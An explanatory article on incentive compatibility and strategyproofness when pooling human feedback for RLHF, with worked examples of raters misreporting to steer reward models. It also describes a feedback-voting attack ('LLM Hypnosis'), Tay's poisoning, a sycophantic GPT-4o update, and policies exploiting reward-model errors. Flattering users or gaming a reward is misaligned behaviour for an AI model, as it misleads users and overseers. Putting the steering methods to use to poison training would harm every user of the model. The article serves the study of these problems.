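# Incentive compatibility and strategyproofness in the aggregation of human feedback for AI training

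## How people's judgements become a training target

Companies train AI systems partly on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Someone who supplies these judgements may care how the finished system behaves, and misreporting a judgement may bring that behaviour closer to what they want. A rule for combining judgements is incentive compatible if such a person does best by reporting honestly. The stronger version, strategyproofness, requires honesty to be best whatever others report. A weaker version requires honesty to be best only on average, provided that the others are honest and the person's beliefs about them are correct. Economists developed both ideas for elections, auctions and similar settings. Researchers have only recently applied them to AI training, mostly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

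Developers use RLHF for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Defining a tactful answer is hard, but most people can say which of two answers is more tactful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed with simulated robots and Atari games that such choices can be enough to train on. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then used the approach to turn GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

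RLHF is now one part of "post-training", the work developers do on a language model after it has learnt to predict text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training also includes training the model to imitate example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF is used where no such check exists, largely for style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

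### From a comparison to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters, the people whose judgements are used in training. Their first job was to write good answers to prompts (the text a user types in). The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the raters' answers to about 13,000 prompts.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise choices, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, which is higher for responses that raters would probably prefer.

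In the last step they trained the language model itself, called the policy at this stage. The policy produced a response to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy drifted away from the model from the first step, because a reward model is only an estimate, and training a policy too hard to maximise its scores leads the policy to exploit its mistakes. This step used 31,000 further prompts and no human judgements. Apart from the example answers, raters influenced InstructGPT only through the reward model.

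The link between choices and scores is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x) and r(y) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(a rater prefers x to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If x has reward 2 and y has reward 1, a rater has about a 73% chance of picking x. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a win.

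Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each recorded choice, the reward model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. If x scores 1 higher than y, the loss is 0.31 when a rater picks x and 1.31 when a rater picks y. The unexpected choice also produces a gradient on the scores about 2.7 times as large. Because one network scores every response to every prompt, a choice about one pair can change the scores of responses that the rater never saw.

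### Whose preferences the score describes

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* that RLHF methods assume there is one true reward function and that raters' choices reflect it, apart from random noise. If 73 out of 100 raters pick x over y, the standard assumption is that all 100 share the same view and each had a 73% chance of picking x. But 73 of them may firmly prefer x while 27 firmly prefer y. The fitted difference in reward is about 1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from that number which case produced it.

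Firm disagreement between raters is fairly common. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen them partly for agreeing with the researchers' own answers and had given them detailed instructions. To save money, the researchers sent most comparisons to a single rater, so disagreement could not show up on most pairs. The raters did have a good deal in common, since a reward model trained on four-fifths of them predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters it had trained on. It is unclear how far this would hold for a less carefully selected group.

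For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to write and rate criteria for good answers to contested prompts. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for an answer free of moral or religious commentary, while another called for the Islamic context that explains the practice. The people behind these criteria would still disagree if they judged more carefully, because they want different things from the model.

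Once raters want different things, any procedure that pools their choices into one score has settled whose wishes prevail and when. That is a collective choice, the subject of social choice theory, and An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that machine-learning systems often make such choices without anyone having examined the rule. The rule can decide everything. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

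| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same 23 people's rankings produce a different winner under each of three voting rules. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses the three head-to-head contests, which form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). It drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B comes first. Some forms of preference training come close to the Borda count under idealised conditions, according to *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook on learning from preferences, though few developers would say they had picked a voting rule.

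To say that one outcome is better than another for a whole group, economists often use social welfare, the sum or average of everyone's utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one person. Take the 100 raters again, and let the 73 be nearly indifferent, with utility 0.6 from x and 0.5 from y, while the 27 get 0 from x and 1 from y. Average utility is about 0.44 for x and 0.64 for y. The reward model nonetheless scores x higher, because a comparison records which response a rater prefers and leaves out by how much. (The averages also presuppose that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, which no set of comparisons can establish.)

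### Who gives the feedback

AI laboratories still hire raters. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026, which covers two versions of its Claude model, describes partnerships with data-work platforms whose workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to make the model misbehave).

Users are a second source of judgements. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) examines this feature as a cheap supplement to hired raters. Anthropic may train on a chat if the user has pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on it or has otherwise given permission, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then a main model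 behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users' votes can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes, which also concerned memory and fresher data, had together weakened its main reward signal. Nothing in that account suggests that users voted dishonestly, so a rule that rewarded honest votes would not have fixed the problem.

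The same document describes training on several reward signals at once, with weights that the company chooses. A rater's potential influence on a present-day model therefore depends on those weights as well as on the rule for combining raters' judgements.

Some projects consult the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gathered principles from the public and trained a language model on them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues later published the same participants' criteria. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, rather than feeding them straight into a reward model, and found about 80% agreement. Its staff then turned the differences into proposed amendments, and the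 company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

### Raters as players in a game

Economists analyse situations like these as games. A rater's type is what the rater alone knows, chiefly their real preferences. The report is what they submit, such as a click, a ranking or a rating, and it may or may not match the type. The mechanism is the rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome. In RLHF, the mechanism is fitting a reward model and training a policy on it, and the outcome is the trained model, plus payments to raters if there are any. Raters' utility depends on the outcome and not on whether each report was sincere, so a rater who cares about the finished model may report falsely to get a model they prefer.

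A best response is the report that gives a rater the highest utility, given what the others report. A strategy is dominant if it is a best response whatever the others do. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the one you prefer is dominant, because your vote either changes nothing or tips the result your way. Equilibrium is a weaker condition. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Driving on the right is an equilibrium in France, but it is not a dominant strategy, because it would be a poor choice where others drive on the left, as in Britain.

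An and Du repeat the description of mechanism design as "inverse game theory", because the designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested players will produce it. A player's regret is the utility from the best possible misreport minus the utility from the truth. Researchers in this field use regret to measure how far a mechanism falls short of being strategyproof. A mechanism is strategyproof if no player has any regret, whatever the players' types and whatever the others report.

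### Why a report may be false

People also give wrong answers by mistake, because they misread, get tired or click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so even on the most one-sided pair, the better clip wins only 95% of the comparisons.

Other raters want to save effort. Cai and Li describe each user by an attentiveness between 0 and 1. If 80% of people would prefer the first response on a careful reading, a fully attentive user picks it with probability 0.8, a half-attentive user with probability 0.65, and a completely inattentive user chooses at random. They propose drawing the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model and discarding the votes of users who do not favour the stronger one often enough. A company has more control over hired raters, since it can monitor their work or slip in questions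 to which it knows the answer. But paying raters also makes the problem worse, because a rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison earns it faster by not reading. Effort is therefore the central difficulty for schemes that pay raters, which must make careful reading worthwhile as well as reward honesty.

Finally, a rater may misreport to steer the model. *Aggregation* calls this strategic annotation and lists it with fatigue and habit as a reason why choices may not reveal preferences. A contractor paid by the piece to compare summaries may not care how the model turns out, but someone who joins a public consultation on how a chatbot should discuss politics probably does. Strategyproofness and its weaker relative address this motive in particular. In the two models above, random slips and coin tosses pull a recorded majority towards an even split without reversing it, and a developer can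 make up for them with more data. But a rater who lies to steer the model chooses the direction of the lie, and every further report from them pushes the same way. Filters for carelessness offer little protection, since such a rater has probably read both responses carefully.

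## How a rater can steer present training methods by misreporting

### An example with two raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give a short arithmetic example of how a rater can benefit from misreporting. They describe each response by its features, which are numbers that measure how much of each quality it has, and each rater by one weight per feature. A rater's reward from a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature.

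Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about brevity, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Response a is fairly brief and fairly warm, with features (1/2, 1/2). Response b is briefer but cold, with features (3/4, 0). The developer estimates each rater's weights from their choices and trains the model to give the response with the higher total reward.

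| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, honest (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1** | **3/4** |
| Rater 1, misreporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total after the misreport** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

If both raters are honest, a wins and rater 1 gets 1/2. But rater 1 can answer like someone who dislikes warmth as much as they like brevity, with weights (1, −1). The total for a then drops to 1/2 and b wins. Under the raters' real weights, rater 1 now gets 3/4 and rater 2 gets nothing, so the real total falls from 1 to 3/4. Any reported weight on warmth below −1/2 has the same effect, so rater 1 doesn't need to choose the false weight precisely.

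Raters in RLHF submit choices rather than weights, but they can get the same result by changing how often they pick each response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater 1 picks b over a only about 56% of the time, because the two rewards differ by 1/4. A rater with weights (1, −1) would pick b about 68% of the time, and anything above about 62% is enough to make b win. Rater 1 could therefore succeed by picking b every time. Kleine Buening and colleagues count this as a misreport because they define honesty as picking each response with the probability implied by the rater's real rewards, though few people would call it lying, since rater 1 does prefer b.

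The rule in this example is Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method that fits a separate reward function to each rater and maximises a cautious estimate of the total. The example assumes so much data that the caution makes no difference. MaxMin-RLHF, another published method, instead makes the worst-off rater as well off as possible. Under that method, rater 1's lie would only produce a tie, because rater 2 gets nothing from b, so Kleine Buening and colleagues change rater 2's weights to (1/2, 1/2). If both raters are honest, each gets 1/2 from a, while b gives 3/4 to rater 1 and only 3/8 to rater 2, so a wins. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), they appear to get 0 from a, which makes them look like the worst-off rater under a. The lowest reward from b is 3/8, so b wins and rater 1 again gets 3/4.

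### How much damage one rater can do

The lie about warmth reduces the two raters' total reward by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can eliminate nearly all of the raters' total reward by overstating how much they care about a feature that nobody values.

Suppose nine of ten raters care only about the first of three features, with a weight of 1/9 each, and the tenth cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Response a has features (0.990, 0, 0) and response b has features (0, 0.1, 0.995). Response a is worth 0.99 in total, all of it to the nine, and b is worth 0.1, all of it to the tenth, so a wins if everyone reports honestly. But if the tenth rater claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, b appears to be worth 0.995 and narrowly wins. The real total then drops from 0.99 to 0.1, and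 shrinking b's second feature would bring that total arbitrarily close to zero.

This case depends on letting one person claim a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer scaled every rater's weights to the same length before adding them up, the other nine raters would easily win. But scaling would not change the outcome of the two-rater example. Rater 1's report would shrink to about (0.71, −0.71), and b would still win, by 0.53 to 0.50.

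### A lie that pays whatever the others report

Rater 1's lie works only against some opponents. If rater 2 had cared twice as much about warmth, a would have won anyway. But Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, find a lie that requires no knowledge of the other raters. This is a reason to doubt that honesty is the safest course for raters who know little about each other.

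In one hypothetical setup, a company trains a single language model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm. Each group reports a reward for every possible response. A group's rewards cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so it cannot gain influence by scaling up all its rewards. In a second version, the highest reward must equal 1 instead. The company maximises the groups' total expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the initial model.

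The group misreports by moving a little reward from the response it likes least to the one it likes most. Training then makes the favourite more likely and the least favourite less likely. The responses in between all become more likely or all become less likely. If they become less likely, the probability they lose goes to the favourite. If they become more likely, the probability they gain comes from the least favourite, so the group benefits in either case.

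Suppose the initial model gives three responses equally often, and two groups of equal size have rewards (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for them. Training uses the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, with a weight of 0.1. If both groups report honestly, the trained model gives the responses 42%, 16% and 42% of the time, and each group expects a reward of 0.34. If group 1 instead reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the model gives group 1's favourite response 79% of the time. Group 1's true expected reward rises to 0.45, and group 2's falls to 0.24.

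Sun and colleagues prove that such a lie exists whenever a group's rewards are not all equal, its lowest reward is above zero and the trained model has some chance of giving every response. A group whose lowest reward is already zero cannot lower it, but some lie still benefits the group if a further condition holds, which Sun and colleagues argue is very likely. Which lie works can then depend on what the other groups report.

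When the lowest reward is above zero, the result also rules out the weaker kind of incentive compatibility. A lie that benefits a group whatever the others report also benefits it when they report honestly, so honest reporting by every group is not an equilibrium. The lie also benefits the group on average, whatever it believes about the others. To remove the incentive to lie, the company would have to change the training rule or charge the groups in a way that cancels the gain.

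Sun and colleagues also tested misreports on Llama-2 7B, a small language model from Meta. In one experiment, group 1 wanted harmless answers and group 2 wanted funny ones. In another, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries that were good overall. Reward models stood in for the groups, and the researchers picked the final model from a set of blended models instead of training a new one each time. Group 1 gained by overstating its size and by subtracting some of group 2's reward from its own report, much as rater 1 pretended to dislike warmth. No people took part, so the experiments are evidence that such misreports work on a real language model, but not that people would make them.

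### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

The methods above keep the preferences of each rater or group separate until the last step, whereas ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. The paper defines a response's Borda count as the average share of comparisons it wins against the others, which produces the same order as the points-based version.

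This is because the fitting adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A response's predicted wins rise with its score, so a response that won more must end up with a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any response any score, conditions that real training meets only roughly.

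Under the Borda count, a voter can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. In the earlier election with 23 voters, C won with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Nine voters ranked B first, C second and A last. If two of them move C to last place, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22 and B wins. As raters, these two would answer honestly whenever they saw B and lie only when choosing between C and A. Someone checking for bias in favour of B could easily miss this.

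A lie of this kind may even leave the group better off. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Honest feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, although the information helps poorer students far more than it bothers the others. Suppose that 40% of users have low incomes, and add a useless third response that everyone ranks last. If everyone is honest, the majority's favourite wins 80% of its comparisons and the response with the grant information wins 70%. If the low-income users pretend to like the majority's favourite least, its share falls to 60% and the grant information comes first. By lying, they have conveyed how much they care, which they could not do honestly because a comparison records only which response a rater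 prefers.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof in a limiting case. In this case, an honest rater always picks the response they prefer, so nobody can exaggerate by answering more firmly. The comparisons in training must also match the choices the model will face in use, and preferences must be linear in known features, as in the two-rater example. The trained model then has the same average effect on everyone as drawing a rater at random for each question and following their choice, so a false answer can only shift some probability towards a response that the rater likes less. The result also requires the model to choose responses with the odds that its scores imply. If the developer trains it further towards the highest-scoring response, as in the Borda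 examples, a few false answers can change which response wins.

### Working out the best lie

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people can work out their best lie in a reasonable time under one common method of learning from demonstrations, in which people perform a task themselves and the system infers what they value. Researchers have hoped that this calculation would take too long, so that a rule open to manipulation in principle might still be safe in practice.

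The system is trained so that certain features of its behaviour, such as how often it visits a given place, match the average of the demonstrations. A strategic demonstrator can work backwards from the behaviour they want. If another person visits the place four times and you want the system to visit it eight times, you can visit it twelve times, because the average of four and twelve is eight. With many features, and limits on what one demonstration can contain, the calculation becomes a least-squares problem. This can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In a toy grid world, the solver found the best demonstration very quickly.

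The calculation uses the other people's demonstrations, which a real demonstrator may not know, and the proof does not cover pairwise comparisons. But raters who compare responses can often gain from a lie that is far from the best one and needs no algorithm, such as pretending to dislike what the other side likes.

### Evidence from deployed systems

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learnt to converse from the tweets people sent it. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues attribute their success to how extreme their messages were and how many they sent. Sending extreme messages resembles rater 1's exaggeration, since both pull a compromise further by overshooting. Sending many messages is a separate problem, because a rule that makes it best to report honestly does not limit how many reports a group can submit. Tay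 also learnt from conversation rather than comparisons, so it is at most a rough analogy for RLHF.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an experimental attack that used votes on a chatbot's answers to change the model's behaviour for all users. The attack needed only ordinary access to the feedback system, and a few hundred examples had measurable effects even when mixed with honest feedback. Votes from real users contributed to OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but those votes were apparently sincere.

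Very little is known about whether hired raters misreport on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that raters might do so to promote narratives they favour, but cite no case of it. Measuring it would be difficult, because a rater who lies to steer the model looks much like one who sincerely disagrees. Cai and Li observe that research on raters' incentives typically assumes that raters are contracted professionals. The theory has therefore focused on a group for which there is hardly any evidence about strategic behaviour, whereas Tay's pranksters were members of the public.

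## Truth as a dominant strategy and truth as an equilibrium

Strategyproofness rules out every lie that could benefit a rater, including those that, like rater 1's lie about warmth, help only when the other raters give certain reports. The weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), rules out only lies that benefit a rater on average when the other raters are honest.

### The two conditions as inequalities

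Take any one rater. Write t for their true type, s for a false report, and R for the reports of all the other raters. The mechanism f turns the reports into a trained model, and u(f(t, R); t) is the utility that a rater of type t gets from the model after reporting t. A mechanism is strategyproof if

u(f(t, R); t) ≥ u(f(s, R); t)

for every rater, every t, every s and every R. In words: whatever a rater wants and whatever the others report, honesty gives the rater at least as much as any lie. The true type t stands after the semicolon on both sides because a lie changes the model but not what the rater wants from it. If chance plays a part, as when a lot breaks a tie, u is an expected utility.

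For BIC, the others' true types T take the place of their reports, and an average takes the place of the case-by-case comparison:

E[u(f(t, T); t)] ≥ E[u(f(s, T); t)]

for every rater, every t and every s. E is the average over T, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is, given their own type. In words: a rater who expects the others to be honest, but does not know what they want, cannot raise their expected utility by lying. The probabilities usually come from a prior that all the raters share.

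Every strategyproof rule is also Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), because if truth-telling is at least as good as lying in every case, it is at least as good on average. Dasgupta and Mishra (2021) note in *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* that a rule is strategyproof if truth-telling is an equilibrium under every possible prior. If a lie helps an agent in even one case, it also helps on average under a prior that makes the others' types in that case nearly certain.

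The revelation principle implies that for any rule under which raters lie in a predictable way, some rule that makes honesty optimal does just as well. Suppose that raters of each type have a best strategy under some rule, honest or not. The developer can ask for their types instead and play those strategies on their behalf. Honesty is then optimal, and the outcome is the same as before. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory, Summer 2015* prove this for dominant strategies, and *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) describes the version for equilibrium. The argument assumes that raters can report their whole type, whereas in RLHF they usually only compare responses.

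### Three raters vote on three responses

Suppose three raters each vote for one of the responses A, B and C. The model learns to give the response with the most votes, and a lot breaks ties. One rater values A at 1, B at v and C at 0, where v lies between 0 and 1. Voting for C can never help this rater, so the only lie worth considering is a vote for B. If the other two agree with each other, they decide the result and the lie makes no difference. That leaves three cases:

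| The other two vote for | Utility from voting A | Utility from voting B | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 (A wins) | v (B wins) | 1 − v |
| A and C | 1 (A wins) | (1 + v)/3 (three-way tie) | (2 − v)/3 |
| B and C | (1 + v)/3 (three-way tie) | v (B wins) | (1 − 2v)/3 |

Honesty is better in the first two cases. But if the others vote for B and C, an honest vote produces a lottery in which C wins a third of the time, while a vote for B guarantees that B wins. The rater gains by lying whenever v is above 1/2. This one case is enough to show that the rule is not strategyproof.

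Now suppose the rater does not know the others' votes and thinks that each of them is equally likely to favour A, B or C, independently of the other. Each row of the table then has probability 2/9. The average advantage of honesty is

2/9 × [(1 − v) + (2 − v)/3 + (1 − 2v)/3] = 4(1 − v)/9,

which is positive for every v below 1. The same calculation applies to the other raters, whichever response they favour, so truth is an equilibrium. A rater with v = 0.9 would gain about 0.27 by lying if they knew that the others were split between B and C. Without that knowledge, the lie costs them about 0.04 on average.

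The result depends on the probabilities. Suppose everyone knows that A is unpopular, and each of the others favours A with probability 0.1 and B or C with probability 0.45 each. The others then split between B and C 40.5% of the time, while the two rows where honesty does better have a probability of only 9% each. At v = 0.9, honesty gains 0.009 from the first row and 0.033 from the second, but loses 0.108 in the third. Lying is better by 0.066, so truth is no longer an equilibrium. Voters reason the same way when they desert a minor party to keep out the major party they dislike.

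Even when truth is an equilibrium, it may not be the only one. If all three raters vote for B regardless of their preferences, no single rater can change the result, so this is also an equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris point out that such untruthful equilibria can produce unacceptable outcomes. BIC guarantees that a rater has no reason to deviate from honesty when the others are honest, but it doesn't guarantee that raters will settle on honesty.

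### Ex post equilibrium

A third condition lies between strategyproofness and BIC. Truth is an ex post equilibrium if honesty is best for each rater whenever the others are honest, whatever their types turn out to be:

u(f(t, T); t, T) ≥ u(f(s, T); t, T)

for every rater, every t, every s and every T. Unlike BIC, this involves no average and no prior, so a rater who learnt everyone's type afterwards would not regret having been honest. Unlike strategyproofness, it considers only honest reports from the others. T also appears after the semicolon because a rater's utility may depend on what the others know.

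Suppose two raters both want a model to give the more accurate of two medical answers, and each has seen part of the evidence. Each reports a number for how strongly their evidence favours the first answer, and the model learns that answer if the sum is positive. If one rater is honest, the other can do no better than to be honest too, because honest numbers produce the answer they both want. But if one rater exaggerates, the other should shift their own number in the opposite direction to cancel the error. Truthful reporting is therefore an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. Bergemann and Morris observe that truthful reporting is always an ex post equilibrium when people share the same interests and differ only in their information.

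Their main example concerns how much of a public good to provide, where each person's benefit depends on their own type plus γ times the sum of the others' types. With suitable payments, truthful reporting is an ex post equilibrium for any γ of zero or more, but a dominant strategy only when γ is zero. For example, with two people and γ = 1/2, if one understates their type by 0.2, the other does best to overstate theirs by 0.1.

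When values are private, meaning that each person's utility depends only on their own type, the ex post condition is equivalent to strategyproofness. Any reports the others might submit, honest or not, could also have been their true types, so an inequality that holds for all possible true types also holds for all possible reports. Bergemann and Morris state this equivalence in an earlier paper, *Robust Mechanism Design*. Most RLHF models used to study misreporting assume private values, giving each rater their own reward function. The assumption is reasonable for matters of taste but less so for questions of fact, where a rater may want the model to reflect what better-informed raters know.

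### What authors mean by "incentive compatible"

Authors use "incentive compatible" without a qualifier for any of the three conditions. In *Algorithmic Game Theory, Summer 2015*, it means that truth is a dominant strategy. Kim, in an economics paper on voting rules, uses it in the Bayesian sense. In *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018), a paper on auctions, it means that truth is an ex post equilibrium. Truth cannot be made a dominant strategy in that setting, because one bidder's false report can cause the auctioneer to overcharge another. "Truthful" and "truthfulness" vary in meaning in the same way.

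The difference matters when comparing results. A proof that no reasonable rule is incentive compatible and a proof that some reasonable rule is can both be correct if the first is about dominant strategies and the second is about equilibrium. "Strategyproof" is less ambiguous, and means the same as "dominant-strategy incentive compatible" (DSIC).

### The menu test

Checking strategyproofness directly means comparing every lie with the truth in every possible situation. A theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1979 gives a more intuitive test. A rater's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about by varying their own report while all the other raters' reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof exactly when every rater who reports honestly always receives their favourite outcome from their menu (as presented in Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022, *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions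 of Matching Mechanisms*).

If a rule is strategyproof, no lie leads to anything the rater likes better, so the honest report must produce the best item on the menu. Conversely, if honesty always produces the best item, the rater can't gain by lying, because the menu depends only on what the others report and a lie can only lead to another item on it.

*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) explains that in a majority vote between "yes" and "no", a voter's menu, meaning the outcomes they can obtain given the other votes, contains both answers if their vote is decisive and otherwise only the answer that will win anyway. An honest vote gets the best item on the menu in both cases, so the rule is strategyproof. A plurality vote between three responses is not. If two raters vote for B and C, the third rater's menu is B for certain, C for certain, or an even lottery over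 all three. An honest vote for A selects the lottery, even if the rater would prefer B for certain to the lottery.

The test also shows that strategyproofness alone guarantees little. A developer who ignores all feedback is using a strategyproof rule, because every rater's menu has one item. A developer who always follows the same rater is also using a strategyproof rule. Basteck and Lojkine describe such a dictator's menu as the set of all possible outcomes and everyone else's as a single outcome.

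Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for AI training. In their setting, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it offers each participant a menu of achievable model behaviours, fixed by the others' reports, and always deploys the participant's favourite from that menu. This is demanding because all the participants share one model, whose behaviour must be the favourite on every menu at once. A clearinghouse that assigns students to schools is less constrained because it can give each student a different item from a different menu.

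The test is more useful for proofs than for audits. An auditor could in principle find a rater's menu by running the rule on every report the rater might make, which takes three runs for the plurality vote. But a rater who labels 20 pairs of responses can submit more than a million different sets of labels, each requiring its own training run. The test also does not supply a list of strategyproof rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that describing all such rules explicitly is a long-standing open problem for participants who maximise expected utility, even when the outcomes are lotteries over a finite set of options.

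### Approximate versions

A rule is approximately strategyproof if no rater can ever gain more than a stated amount, usually written ε, by lying. The formal definition subtracts ε from the right-hand side of the first inequality. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this version because a developer who estimates preferences from a limited number of comparisons makes errors that can create small incentives to lie. Their bound on the gain halves when each rater labels four times as many comparisons, other things being equal.

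Approximate strategyproofness is a weak guarantee when ε is large. In the plurality example, a rater can gain at most (2v − 1)/3, which is always less than 1/3, so the rule is approximately strategyproof with an ε of 1/3. But that is a large ε on a scale where the best response is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0.

BIC also has an approximate version, which limits the average gain from lying. With the odds of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, no rater can gain more than about 0.105 on average. Another version limits how often lying would help a rater, rather than how much. In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, Halpern, Li and Procaccia attribute this version to earlier work by Mandal and Parkes. The two measures can give different results. When all three responses are equally popular, honesty is best on average, yet a rater with v above 1/2 would have gained from lying in two cases out of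 nine.

### Ordinal BIC

Whether plurality is BIC can depend on how strongly raters feel. With the odds of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the average advantage of honesty for the rater who favours A is 0.285 − 0.39v, where v is the value they place on their second choice. This rater therefore does better by lying only if v is above about 0.73. If the developer knew that no rater valued their second choice that highly, truth would still be an equilibrium, but rankings and comparisons do not show how strongly raters feel.

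Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility (ordinal BIC) requires that honesty maximise a rater's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking, given their beliefs and honest reports from the others. Equivalently, honesty must give the rater at least as good a chance as any lie of getting their first choice, at least as good a chance of getting one of their top two, and so on down the ranking. *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules* (Majumdar and Sen, 2004) applied this condition to voting.

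Both requirements are easy to check for the rater who prefers A to B and B to C:

| Beliefs about the others' favourites | Report | Chance that A wins | Chance that A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | Honest (A) | 63% | 81% |
| Equal odds | Lie (B) | 19% | 81% |
| A 0.1, B 0.45, C 0.45 | Honest (A) | 32.5% | 66% |
| A 0.1, B 0.45, C 0.45 | Lie (B) | 4% | 77% |

With equal odds, honesty is at least as good in both columns, so the rule is ordinally BIC. With the uneven odds, lying greatly reduces the chance that A wins but increases the chance of avoiding C. A rater who mainly wants to avoid C will therefore lie.

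Halpern and colleagues prove that plurality is ordinally BIC for a broad class of beliefs. Roughly, each voter must think their favourite is at least as likely to lead any given rival in the other voters' ballots as to trail it. Equal odds meet this condition, but the uneven odds do not for a rater who favours A, because that rater expects A to trail.

### Resistance to groups

Strategyproofness means that no single rater can gain by lying. A rule is group strategyproof if no group of raters can coordinate their reports so that every member gains. In a stricter version, no group can make one member better off without making another worse off.

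A strategyproof rule can still let raters gain by lying together. Suppose three raters vote separately on whether a model should have each of three features: citing sources, making jokes and keeping its answers short. The majority decides each vote, and each rater has a different favourite feature. A rater gains 3 if the model adopts their favourite and loses 1 for each other feature it adopts. If everyone is honest, each feature gets one vote, so the model adopts none of them and everyone gets 0. No rater can do better by lying alone. But two raters can agree to vote for each other's favourites as well as their own. The model then adopts both features, the two raters get 2 each, and the third loses 2.

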